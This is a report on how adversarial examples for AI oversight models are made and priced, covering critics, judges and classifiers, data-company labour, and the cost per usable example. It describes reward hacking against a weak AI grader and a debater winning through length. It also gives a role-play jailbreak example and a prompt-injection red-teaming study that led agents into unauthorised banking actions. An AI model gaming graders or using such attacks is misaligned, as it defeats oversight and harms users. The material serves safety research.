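# Who writes the adversarial examples that train AI oversight models, and what they cost

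## What oversight models learn from adversarial examples

Oversight models are AI systems that criticise, judge, filter or monitor the output of other AI systems. Developers train many of them on adversarial examples, which are texts written to mislead a judge, hide a fault from a critic, or make a model misbehave. Examples include a persuasive case for a wrong answer and a working program with a deliberately added bug. People are paid to write some of these texts, and AI models write the rest.

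The research field behind this work is called scalable oversight. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe the field's problem as how people can give a model useful feedback on tasks they find hard to evaluate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the term for supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

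### Why people need help with checking

A person checking a model's answer may lack the knowledge or time to spot an error. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review model-written code. The programmers spent around fifty minutes on each piece but caught fewer of the deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. The volume of work to check makes these shortages worse. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

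Poor checking also affects how a model is trained, because developers train it on human ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings will teach a model merely to sound truthful. The same thing happens when a weak AI model does the rating. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and had a smaller model grade its solutions. The grades went up while the share of correct answers went down. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learns to exploit the grader's errors.

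Oversight models are meant to help because checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding it. Confirming that line 12 of a program contains a bug takes less work than searching the whole program for bugs. When Saunders and colleagues gave people model-written criticisms of text summaries, the people found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. But a model's criticism gave no significant help when McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to pick the correct solution from pairs of programs for hard competition problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier experiments with four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

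Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. They add that human operators may therefore struggle to verify the oversight. If an oversight model has learned something wrong, the error can then pass unnoticed into the systems it checks.

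### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning means showing a model many worked examples and adjusting it until it produces similar ones. To train a critic this way, a developer collects answers, pays people to write criticisms of them, and trains the model to write similar criticisms.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a critic model with ratings instead of finished examples. The critic writes several criticisms of the same answer, people rate them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the critic so that its criticisms get higher predicted ratings. Adversarial examples can be used in training with either ratings or finished examples, as answers for the critic to examine or as texts it learns from directly.

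A model can do well on material that resembles its training data and badly on other material. Researchers therefore also test it on data unlike its training data (out-of-distribution testing). For a critic trained mostly on bugs that people inserted, an informative test uses bugs that a language model produced by accident.

### Four kinds of oversight model

A critic takes in a question and an answer and writes out the faults it finds. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a story ends with the last words of a king named Steve, which reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. The answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it "should mention that the setting is a video game." They trained their critic by supervised fine-tuning on human-written critiques. McAleese and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic for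 computer code whose comments each refer to a quoted passage of the answer.

A judge, which can be a person or a model, takes in a question, one or more answers and sometimes the arguments for them, and decides which answer or argument is right. A reward model does a similar job but returns a number that predicts how good an output is, which it learns to do from human or AI ratings. A model that answers yes or no can also be used to produce a number. Saunders and colleagues divide the probability the model gives to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Kenton and colleagues ask their judge the same question eight times and use the share of favourable votes as the reward. Their judge is an off-the-shelf model that they never train, so the other model has time to learn its weaknesses.

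The intended user affects what an oversight model should learn. Trębacz and colleagues accept a reward model that raises too many alarms during training, because no person has to read them. For a reviewer that programmers use, they want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P is a probability and C a cost. A critic built to this standard must recognise sound work as well as faults, so a training set made up entirely of flawed answers would serve it poorly.

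A safety classifier labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one for what users type and one for its Claude models' replies. Anthropic started from a written policy, had Claude generate prompts and replies for each class of content in it, and varied these by translating them and imitating known attacks. The company added harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms. About a year later, it described a successor that reads each reply together with the request, because a reply about "food flavorings" can look innocent unless you know the user has made the phrase a code word.

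Safety classifiers need examples of both harmful and legitimate requests, because topics such as self-harm or cyber abuse also come up in journalism, victim support and defensive work. The policy behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier with publicly available weights, therefore lists the legitimate uses to allow beside each behaviour to block. Its developers finalised the policy before they generated any training records.

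A trained debater writes arguments for a judge and learns from the judge's verdicts. It is given a question and either an answer to defend or an opponent's solution to attack. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, one player solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. If the solver's reward is r, the opponent receives 1 − r. The opponent acts as a critic, but it is rewarded for persuading the judge rather than for writing critiques that a rater finds accurate. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room for explanation.

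### Arguments, planted errors and red-team attempts

Someone, or some model, has to write the adversarial examples, and they come as three main products.

Arguments for a false answer train and test judges and debaters. Carro and colleagues built debates around pairs of statements on technical topics. In one pair, the true statement is that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aviation, and the false one is that policy was still at the stage of exploratory research. A writer who had to defend the false statement could argue as follows:

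A government cannot restrict a market that does not yet exist. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, before a prototype had flown.

The opening sentence is accurate, but the argument misleads by leaving out Concorde, the British-French airliner that was already making test flights. A judge who knows the subject will notice the omission at once, so experiments need judges who don't know the subject. Michael and colleagues asked judges about short stories that only the debaters had read. The judges saw the arguments and any brief quotations the debaters chose to reveal.

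A planted error is a fault that a writer deliberately puts into a good answer while recording what and where it is. The writer's record then serves as a reference when people rate critiques of the damaged answer. Suppose a program should open files only inside the folder "/safedir". A sound check and a faulty one can look much alike:

```python
# sound
os.path.commonpath([path, "/safedir"]) == "/safedir"

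# faulty
path.startswith("/safedir")
```

The faulty line tests only whether the path begins with the right letters, so a file in "/safedir_old" passes too. In McAleese and colleagues' example, ChatGPT made this mistake unprompted. CriticGPT pointed it out but also overstated the severity of other issues in the same program. A person planting the error would replace the correct line with the faulty one and describe the problem as if they had found it in a code review.

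Red-team attempts are inputs written to make a model break its rules or to get past a safety classifier. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. If a practice model were told never to reveal a mustard recipe, a red-team attempt might ask it for a scene in which a cook dictates the recipe to an apprentice, including every quantity. Role-play of this kind was among the more successful strategies when Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers.

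### Why ordinary data are not enough

A developer could train a critic on ordinary answers from a deployed model instead of commissioned examples, but many of those answers contain no serious fault for the critic to find. When an answer is flawed, a rater who does not know where the fault is may be unable to confirm an obscure objection, may overlook what the critique missed, and may end up rewarding style. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially on low-rated code taken directly from ChatGPT's training data. Agreement improved significantly when the code contained a planted error and the raters had a description of it. Critics trained without planted errors did much worse in automated tests, and the team suspects that inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model.

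Good arguments for false answers are also scarce in ordinary model output, since developers train models to be truthful. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their AI debaters to keep to an assigned line of reasoning, because two debaters on opposite sides might otherwise have ended up arguing the same position in different words.

### Who writes the examples, and what skill might buy

Adversarial examples come from crowdworkers, contracted experts and AI models. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms, which do little to screen for expertise. Contracted experts have a professional or tested skill, and developers usually hire them by the hour through data companies, which recruit and manage them. Developers can also prompt AI models for adversarial examples or train models to write them. Projects often mix these sources. Anthropic, for example, combined synthetic prompts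 from Claude with harmless queries from a contractor.

These sources differ greatly in price, so a developer needs to know what benefit a more skilled or better-paid writer brings. There is good reason to expect some benefit. When Michael and colleagues had a single adviser argue for a wrong answer, human advisers, most of them from a university debate team, deceived the judges far more often than GPT-4 did. A judge that has seen only clumsy deception may be unprepared for skilled deception.

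But harder examples are not always more useful. The planted errors that McAleese and colleagues paid for were more severe and harder for people to find than the bugs raters had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output. They were also different in kind, and the critic learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rare among them. A skilled writer can make a fault subtle without making it resemble the faults a model produces on its own. A critic can also be useful without being the most expert party. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that filtered critiques from weaker supervisors improved a stronger model, and argues that critiquing requires less of a supervisor than labelling or judging the whole task.

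The direct way to test whether oversight models learn more from skilled writers' examples would be to hire writers of different skill for the same task, train one model on each group's work, and compare the models on fresh data. Few studies have done this. Michael and colleagues varied the debaters but measured human judges, and McAleese and colleagues varied whether the training data contained planted errors, not who planted them. Some of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as writing reading-comprehension questions that fool a model, or training a model to resist attacks. These tasks can show whether a model learns more from skilled writers' data, but answering questions about a passage is a different job from finding faults in another model's work. Cost helps explain why there are so few direct tests. McAleese and colleagues thought it would be ideal to train complete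 coding models with and without a critic's help and compare the results, but decided this was too expensive.

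## Who is hired, through whom, and at what rate

AI companies have their models attacked and criticised by contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary users (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*). Employees have secure jobs and usually understand the technology. But Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that employees may have little training in law, history or other languages, and may be unable to refuse an assignment. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023. According to Gillespie and colleagues, such partnerships sometimes offer prestige, job prospects or free use of the company's models instead of a wage. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

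Developers increasingly go to outside firms for a steady supply of training data, because volunteers and visiting experts can find weaknesses but don't provide that supply.

### The data companies

Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing are among the best-known data companies, which recruit people and sell their work to AI developers. They present themselves as something like Uber for AI-training talent, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI, $10 billion for Mercor and $2.2 billion for Turing.

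In November 2025 Mercor was paying its workers more than $1.5 million a day, according to *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, Lora Kelley reported in a New York Times article that The Star also ran as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Most of this work is not adversarial. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, which Longreads describes as a record of precarious and exploitative labour. Many of them wrote example answers, or checklists for grading answers. Some had to write "stumpers", requests that make a model fail, because the client wanted checklists only for tasks its model could not yet do. Red-teaming is a separate service, which Contrary Research lists among those that Mercor's experts provide. Little reporting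 covers adversarial writers alone, so much of the evidence below on pay and conditions concerns data workers in general.

Scale AI claims more than 700,000 contributors with degrees, and Surge AI promotes its Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. These claims describe everyone a company could call on, so a buyer may not get the people advertised. Crowdwork platforms are also moving toward experts, who now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

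### From the request to the finished example

An AI company whose safety classifier misses harmful requests in German might tell a data company what kind of examples it wants, and the data company would estimate the cost and look for writers. In 2026, Mercor advertised a job that would suit such an order, listed on AITraining.jobs as *Bilingual German Generalist Expert*, without naming the client. The job paid $48 to $52 an hour for writing German prompts on sensitive subjects, classifying prompts and conversations, flagging adversarial phrasing and recording the reasons. Applicants needed near-native German and a bachelor's degree, finished or under way, but no experience with AI.

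Recruits also arrive by word of mouth. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay for Wired, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler recalls learning about Mercor from a comment in an unofficial Facebook group for the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union. The commenter said the company was paying writers $150 an hour. Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars. Some employers look for imagination. Diversify Tech's *AI Red Teamer @ July AI*, for example, is an advert for "writers, storytellers and creative thinkers".

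An AI often conducts the interview. Mercor requires everyone it takes on to complete an AI video interview and tests for the particular role. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a content marketer with the pseudonym Katya, spoke to an AI voice called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. The company micro1 uses an AI interviewer named Zara and bases the questions on the skill the applicant chooses, according to AITraining.jobs' *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur* listing. SuperAnnotate disqualifies applicants who consult Google, ChatGPT or notes, according to AITraining.jobs' *Swedish Team Lead at SuperAnnotate*.

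Automated interviews let a company screen far more people than it needs. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. The interviews may well filter out people who know nothing about their claimed field. It is less clear whether they identify people who are good at misleading a judge or hiding a fault, since most professions don't require either skill.

Once hired, a writer joins a group chat, sometimes in the middle of a project, and receives instructions and a target time. Finished work goes to reviewers. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes the possible checks: automated tests, tasks with known answers, review by other workers, an expert's ruling on disputes, and a final acceptance test by the buyer. Reviewers have their own pay scale. In December 2026, SuperAnnotate was offering up to $60 an hour for someone to oversee the quality of Swedish work.

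The AI company then trains a model on the batch and looks at the effect. According to Dzieza, the project usually pauses at this point. The company may ask for more of the same, ask for something slightly different, or decide it has enough.

### Advertised rates

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) counted 4,968 open jobs on 5 December 2026, drawn from data companies' public job boards. Among those with a stated rate, the median was $50 an hour and the typical range was $35 to $150. The median was $90 for red-teaming and safety jobs, compared with $80 for jobs in law, medicine and finance.

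Rates vary greatly between companies. The table shows each company's median advertised rate for 4 December, taken from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

| Kind of work | Lowest company median, per hour | Highest company median, per hour | Jobs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and AI safety | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) | Open to US residents |
| Law, medicine and finance combined | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) | Open to US residents |
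| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | All countries |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | All countries |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | All countries |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | All countries |

For red-teaming, Alignerr and Handshake AI fell between the extremes, at $63 and $95. Rates in the other rows vary partly because some companies recruit where wages are low. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying company typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The categories are also broad. "Red-teaming and AI safety" includes Mercor's German job, which asked for no technical background, and presumably jobs for security specialists. A high rate may therefore reflect a rare skill, a generous company or an urgent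 order.

The highest rates go to a few professions. According to PYMNTS, Bloomberg found recruiters in October 2026 offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. A year earlier, Surge AI had offered as much as $1,000 an hour to startup chief executives and venture capital partners, while Mercor's contract rates ran from $20 to $185. Those offers were for training AI in general. For red-teaming, companies advertise $50 to $150, which is a better starting point for a budget.

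### What workers receive and what the AI company pays

Contractors can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours of work they will get. Mercor's $4 million a day, divided among its 30,000 contractors, averages about $133 each, which is less than three hours' pay at $50 an hour. Individual earnings vary widely. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month and a linguist who had gone five months without work after a steady year.

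Futurism, drawing on a documentary by the journalist Karen Hao, cites a study of data workers led by the labour researcher Tim Newman. About 86% of them had struggled to pay their bills the previous year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance. The study covers data workers in general, so contracted experts may do better. Still, one person in the documentary had a doctorate from an Ivy League university and was living on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour.

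Some hours also go unpaid. Chris, a television producer in Dzieza's feature, was afraid of losing his place for being slow, so he switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions and when he worked past the target time. Someone who records four hours at $50 an hour and works a fifth hour off the clock earns $40 an hour.

The AI company's payment has to cover the writer's wage, recruitment, review, rejected work and the data company's profit, so these wage figures are only a lower limit on what it pays. We can't tell from them how the rest is divided between costs and profit. Buteau argues that a data company often gains or loses its margin in quality control, but gives no figure.

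Dzieza's reporting shows how the data company's margin can shrink. The company quotes the client a price before the work begins. If the client then changes the instructions and each task takes longer, the quote is too low. For example, a hypothetical company that charges $300 for a task and expects it to need four hours at $50 an hour has $100 left for everything else. An extra hour of writing uses up half of that. The company can accept the loss, cut pay or tell people to work faster. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while pay and time allowances fell as projects went on.

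### Conditions that can affect quality

Katya's third project was nearly identical to her first, but she had to stump the model as well as write the checklist. She had no extra time for the harder task and earned $8 an hour less. Another worker, a retail expert, wrote requests for business dashboards that a model would fail to produce. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for a request they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human.

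Data companies forbid workers from using chatbots to write examples, because they sell verified human expertise. A developer that pays for expert work may still get a chatbot's work and be unable to tell. This can skew comparisons between human-written and model-written examples, since a model may have written some of the examples labeled as human.

The monitoring software was supposed to prevent such cheating. Mercor's program, Insightful, tracks working time to the second and sends a query when a worker stops typing for a few minutes. Workers can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive. Searching for a weakness in a model is slow and involves a lot of reading and thinking, so the system suits it less well than steady typing.

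Projects also start and stop with little warning. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined and cancelled it within the week. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed. On that project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Workers on Surge AI's platform often learn that they have lost the job when they log in and find no tasks and no explanation.

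Managers refer to the buyer only as "the client", and contracts forbid workers to describe their projects except in general terms. A writer who doesn't know which model will learn from the examples can't study that model's mistakes. McAleese and colleagues found that planted errors differed in kind from ChatGPT's natural ones, and secrecy makes that gap harder to close. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that secrecy also holds down wages, because workers can't prove what they have done. For the same reason, a company looking for someone with a record of fooling models may not recognise a good candidate.

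The best-documented pay cut came in November 2025, when Mercor told thousands of contractors that a large project for Meta was ending and then offered them similar work for less money, according to Business Insider. Dzieza reports that the rate fell from $21 an hour to $16, which was below California's minimum wage. The contractors were labelling videos, which takes far less skill than adversarial writing. Katya turned down the $16 offer. A company that loses its better writers this way may not notice until the quality drops.

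Workers have sued over these arrangements. Dzieza counted three class actions against Mercor in six months, after similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI. The plaintiffs argue that they should count as employees rather than independent contractors because the companies control their work so closely. Contractors have no right to overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

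Some workers describe better conditions. Katya enjoyed her first project, and people who joined Mercor early said it paid better than its rivals and gave them human supervisors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) likewise describes a trade with high pay and flexible remote work in which even elite workers are expendable. Dzieza's interviews give a buyer good reason to ask how much time writers had, whether their pay changed during the project and what feedback they received, though the interviews do not measure how much pressure damages the data.

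### The psychological cost of harmful material

Red-teaming can involve graphic violence, hate speech, child abuse and self-harm. Social media moderators review such material after others post it, while red-teamers have to imagine it, ask for it and read what the model produces. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which repeated exposure caused psychological harm to moderators and crowdworkers. They found few, if any, studies of red-teamers, and non-disclosure agreements make such studies difficult. The risk to red-teamers is plausible, but nobody yet knows how common or severe the harm is.

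How distressing the work is probably depends on the task. Writing a false argument about aviation policy is unlikely to upset anyone, but spending weeks on racist abuse might. Some people also cope better than others. Gillespie and colleagues raise another problem with attacks about race, gender or sexuality. People from the targeted groups may notice harms that others miss, but a company that hires them for this reason asks them to dwell on their own mistreatment.

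Little is publicly known about what employers do to protect these workers. Zhang and colleagues, who include staff responsible for red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, treat the design of safeguards as an open research question. In its German advert, Mercor asked for "sound judgment around sensitive and dual-use information", but its description of the role mentioned no counselling, limit on exposure or right to skip a topic. Data companies don't owe contractors healthcare or paid breaks, so a writer who needs treatment or time away may have to pay for it.

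In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, a worker alleges that he accepted a Mercor project without knowing what it involved and then had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. According to the complaint, he risked losing access to the platform if he abandoned the project.

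## From an hourly rate to the cost of one usable example

An hourly rate is a poor guide to the price of an example, because writers' output per hour varies so much. Some submit twenty texts an hour, of which two or three succeed, while others spend two working days on a single task. To compare them, a developer needs the cost of one usable example, meaning one that passes checking and goes into the training set.

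### The formula

The developer usually pays for failed submissions as well as good ones. Dividing the cost of a submission by the yield, which is the share of submissions that turn out usable, spreads the cost of the failures over the examples the developer keeps. Fixed costs come on top:

cost per usable example = (hourly cost × hours per submission + bonus per submission + checking per submission) ÷ yield + fixed costs ÷ number of usable examples

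The hourly cost is the writer's wage plus any fee to a data company. Hours per submission include time spent reading the instructions and trying ideas that don't work. Checking covers everything spent deciding whether to keep a text. Fixed costs are recruiting and training writers, the software they use, and the researchers' time.

Suppose a programmer who costs $60 an hour plants one error every half hour, and a reviewer's time costs $10 per error. Each submission then costs $40. If half are usable, each usable example costs $80. Fixed costs of $8,000 spread over 400 usable examples add $20, for a total of $100.

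A bonus paid only for usable examples can add less to the cost of each one than checking every submission does. At a 10% yield, a $5 bonus adds $5 per usable example. Checking adds $10 even if it costs only $1 per submission, because the developer checks an average of ten submissions to find one usable example.

Nearly all ordinary texts are usable, and checking them adds a small but significant cost. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, 16 undergraduates wrote 800 requests for legal advice at $7 an hour, or 70 cents per request. Two legal experts spent 15 hours each reviewing the requests at $15 an hour, which added 56 cents per request. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of document search, annotators spent ten minutes on each question and validators spent four, for a total of about $1.63 per question at the base rate of $7 an hour.

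### Seven red-teamers at $52 a success

Few studies of adversarial writing publish enough figures to fill in the formula, but *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper tests a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Seven expert red-teamers, recruited through a specialist company, tried to make four models take unauthorised actions in simulated banking tasks. They worked for 144 hours at a total cost of about $20,000 and submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded.

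| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| $20,000 ÷ 144 hours | $139 an hour |
| $20,000 ÷ 2,894 submissions | $6.91 a submission |
| 386 ÷ 2,894 | 13.3% yield |
| $6.91 ÷ 0.133 | $52 a success |

On average, a submission took three minutes and a success took 22 minutes. The hourly figure is near the top of the advertised range for red-teaming, though it presumably includes the company's share.

Several things make $52 a low estimate. Checking was almost free because the simulated bank automatically showed whether an attack had achieved its exact goal. An attack counted as a success if it worked on any of the four models, with the text delivered either normally or as an image. The $20,000 covers the human red-teaming but not the researchers' time or the cost of running the target models. If those came to, say, $15,000, each success would cost $39 more. The attacks were also meant for testing a defence.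 A developer choosing training data might discard near-duplicates, and if it kept only half of the successes, each one kept would cost $104 before fixed costs.

### Low yields and long hours

For crowdworkers, the cost of a usable example depends mostly on the yield, the share of attempts that succeed. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write questions about Wikipedia passages, with a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. A typical question took about a minute to write, but only 1.86% were valid and fooled the model, so each success took 81 minutes of writing. At that yield, one success requires about 54 questions and, because three other workers checked every question, more than 160 checks.

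In the same study, a better yield cut the time needed for each success. In the most efficient arrangement, a second model suggested both a question and its answer, and the worker could accept, edit or reject them. The typical time per question fell by only about a quarter, to 44 seconds, but the yield rose to 9.46%, and a success took 11 minutes. Models trained on questions written this way did better on some tests and worse on others.

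Expert work costs more mainly because each piece takes longer. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote rubrics (grading checklists) for notes that an AI system had made from medical appointments. Each clinician also picked the best and worst of several notes. The team accepted a rubric only if an AI grader using it scored the best note above the worst across three runs. The clinicians spent 919 hours, which the team priced at $100 an hour, and wrote 5,797 rubrics. About 3,100 passed, and the final benchmark used 1,646, two for each case. The cost was about $16 per rubric written, $29.50 per rubric accepted and $56 per rubric used. A seller could reasonably quote any of these figures, so a buyer comparing prices should ask which one is meant.

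Broader professional tasks take much longer. For *ProfBench* (2025), each expert spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, writing a request and 15 to 60 grading criteria, then assessing models' answers. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the expert's time alone would cost $1,000 to $2,000 a task.

That agrees with what developers pay for automatically graded training tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 a task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. One founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality. These tasks are not necessarily adversarial, but for a hard task, as for a planted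 error, someone has to confirm that the intended answer is right and that the grader recognises it.

Experts can have low yields too, and the order of the checks then affects the cost. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of expert-written questions meant to defeat the best models of the time. Its organisers logged more than 70,000 attempted questions. About 13,000 stumped the models, and 2,500 ended up in the exam, a yield of under 4%. Models tried every question first, so human reviewers never had to read the roughly 57,000 that didn't stump them. If a review cost $20, this screening would reduce the reviewing cost per final question from $560 to $104.

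Hard questions are also expensive to check. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), experts who wrote and validated questions for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, earned about $100 an hour. Skilled people from outside the field spent more than half an hour trying to answer each question. At the experts' rate, half an hour of checking would cost $50, about the full cost of one success in the red-teaming study.

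### What model-written text costs

For a model, tokens replace hours. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and model providers charge by the million. Leaving out fixed costs, the formula becomes:

cost per usable example = (tokens × price per token + checking per submission) ÷ yield

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared people and models at labelling opinions in German restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per sentence, including labels from three people and platform fees. The team estimated that a model using roughly 10,000 tokens per sentence would cost no more than $0.0025 per sentence on their own hardware and $0.36 through GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. The choice of model can therefore change the price more than a hundredfold, and GPT-5.2 Pro is not much cheaper than three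 crowdworkers.

These prices are for labelling, which is much easier than adversarial writing. A labeller chooses from a short list of categories, and almost every answer is usable in some form. Someone arguing for a false answer has to invent the argument, and most attempts may fail.

Planted errors are a closer comparison. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) put bugs into existing Python programs in several ways and kept the bugs that made at least one of the program's own tests fail. They trained a small model on successful repairs of each kind of bug and measured how many real software problems it could solve.

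| How the bug was made | Cost per attempt | Yield | Cost per working bug | Real problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 0.38¢ | 56.0% | 0.7¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 3.93¢ | 35.0% | 11.2¢ | 8.8% |
| A model undoes an earlier change to the program | 5.53¢ | 33.8% | 16.4¢ | 9.2% |
| A script alters the code at random | about 0¢ | 40.2% | about 0¢ | 8.6% |

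The cheapest of the three kinds of model-written bug was also the least useful for training. But overall, price did not predict usefulness well, since the random alterations cost almost nothing and worked nearly as well as the most expensive bugs. These results come from a model trained to repair code rather than criticise it, so a critic might benefit from different bugs.

Yang and colleagues spent $1,360 on model calls to create 50,000 bugs, or under 3 cents each. The work also took about 20 hours of one researcher's time, which at a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $2,000, more than the model calls. The cost stayed low because the programs' existing tests checked every bug, so no one had to read them.

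Nothing comparable exists for a misleading legal argument. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions drafted with GPT-4o, each legal expert received about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate 60. That is 94 cents an item for less than two minutes' work. Suppose a model writes a false argument in 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, which costs 3 cents, and an expert needs $5 worth of time to check it. If 20% of the arguments are usable, each usable one costs $25.15, including 15 cents for the writing. A model ten times as expensive would be worth using if it raised the usable share to 25%, because the cost would fall to $21.20.

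Some cost comparisons omit this checking. Shah and colleagues report that a model wrote rubrics for 2 cents each, about a thousandth of the clinicians' price. But the clinicians' rubrics, at $29.50 each, had passed the acceptance test, which the team did not apply to the model's rubrics. Before anyone could run that test on new cases, a clinician would have to choose the best and worst notes. Five minutes of that work at $100 an hour would cost $8.33, roughly 400 times the price of the model's rubric. In the last three of seven experiments, the untested rubrics still agreed with clinicians' rankings of the notes about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

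### When ten times the wage is cheaper

If a crowdworker earns $12 an hour, an expert earns $120, and each takes ten minutes to write a critique, the writing costs $2 and $20. If checking is free, the expert is cheaper per usable critique only when their yield, the share of their critiques that are usable, is more than ten times the crowdworker's. If each critique also needs a $10 check, the totals are $12 and $30, and the expert breaks even at two and a half times the crowdworker's yield. With these totals, a usable critique costs $120 from a crowdworker with a 10% yield, $120 from an expert with a 25% yield, and $75 from an expert with a 40% yield.

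In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) report how long it took them to write questions that fooled a model, apparently the same one that Bartolo and colleagues used. All three have postgraduate training in linguistics and language technology. Working alone, they fooled the model with 21 of 49 questions, at nearly 26 minutes per success. Working together took more combined time per success, 46 minutes for pairs and 74 for groups of three.

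The table compares their solo work with that of the unaided crowdworkers. The wages are hypothetical, as is the checking cost of 50 cents a question, which would pay three people at $10 an hour for a minute each.

| | Crowdworkers at $10 an hour | Linguists at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time per success | 81 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Writing cost per success | $13.51 | $42.70 |
| Questions to check per success | 54 | 2.3 |
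| Checking cost per success | $26.88 | $1.17 |
| Total | $40.39 | $43.87 |

If only writing is counted, a successful example costs about three times as much from the linguists as from the crowdworkers. When checking is included, the two groups cost nearly the same, and the linguists are cheaper if each check costs more than about 57 cents. At $2 a check, a successful example costs $121 from the crowdworkers and $47 from the linguists.

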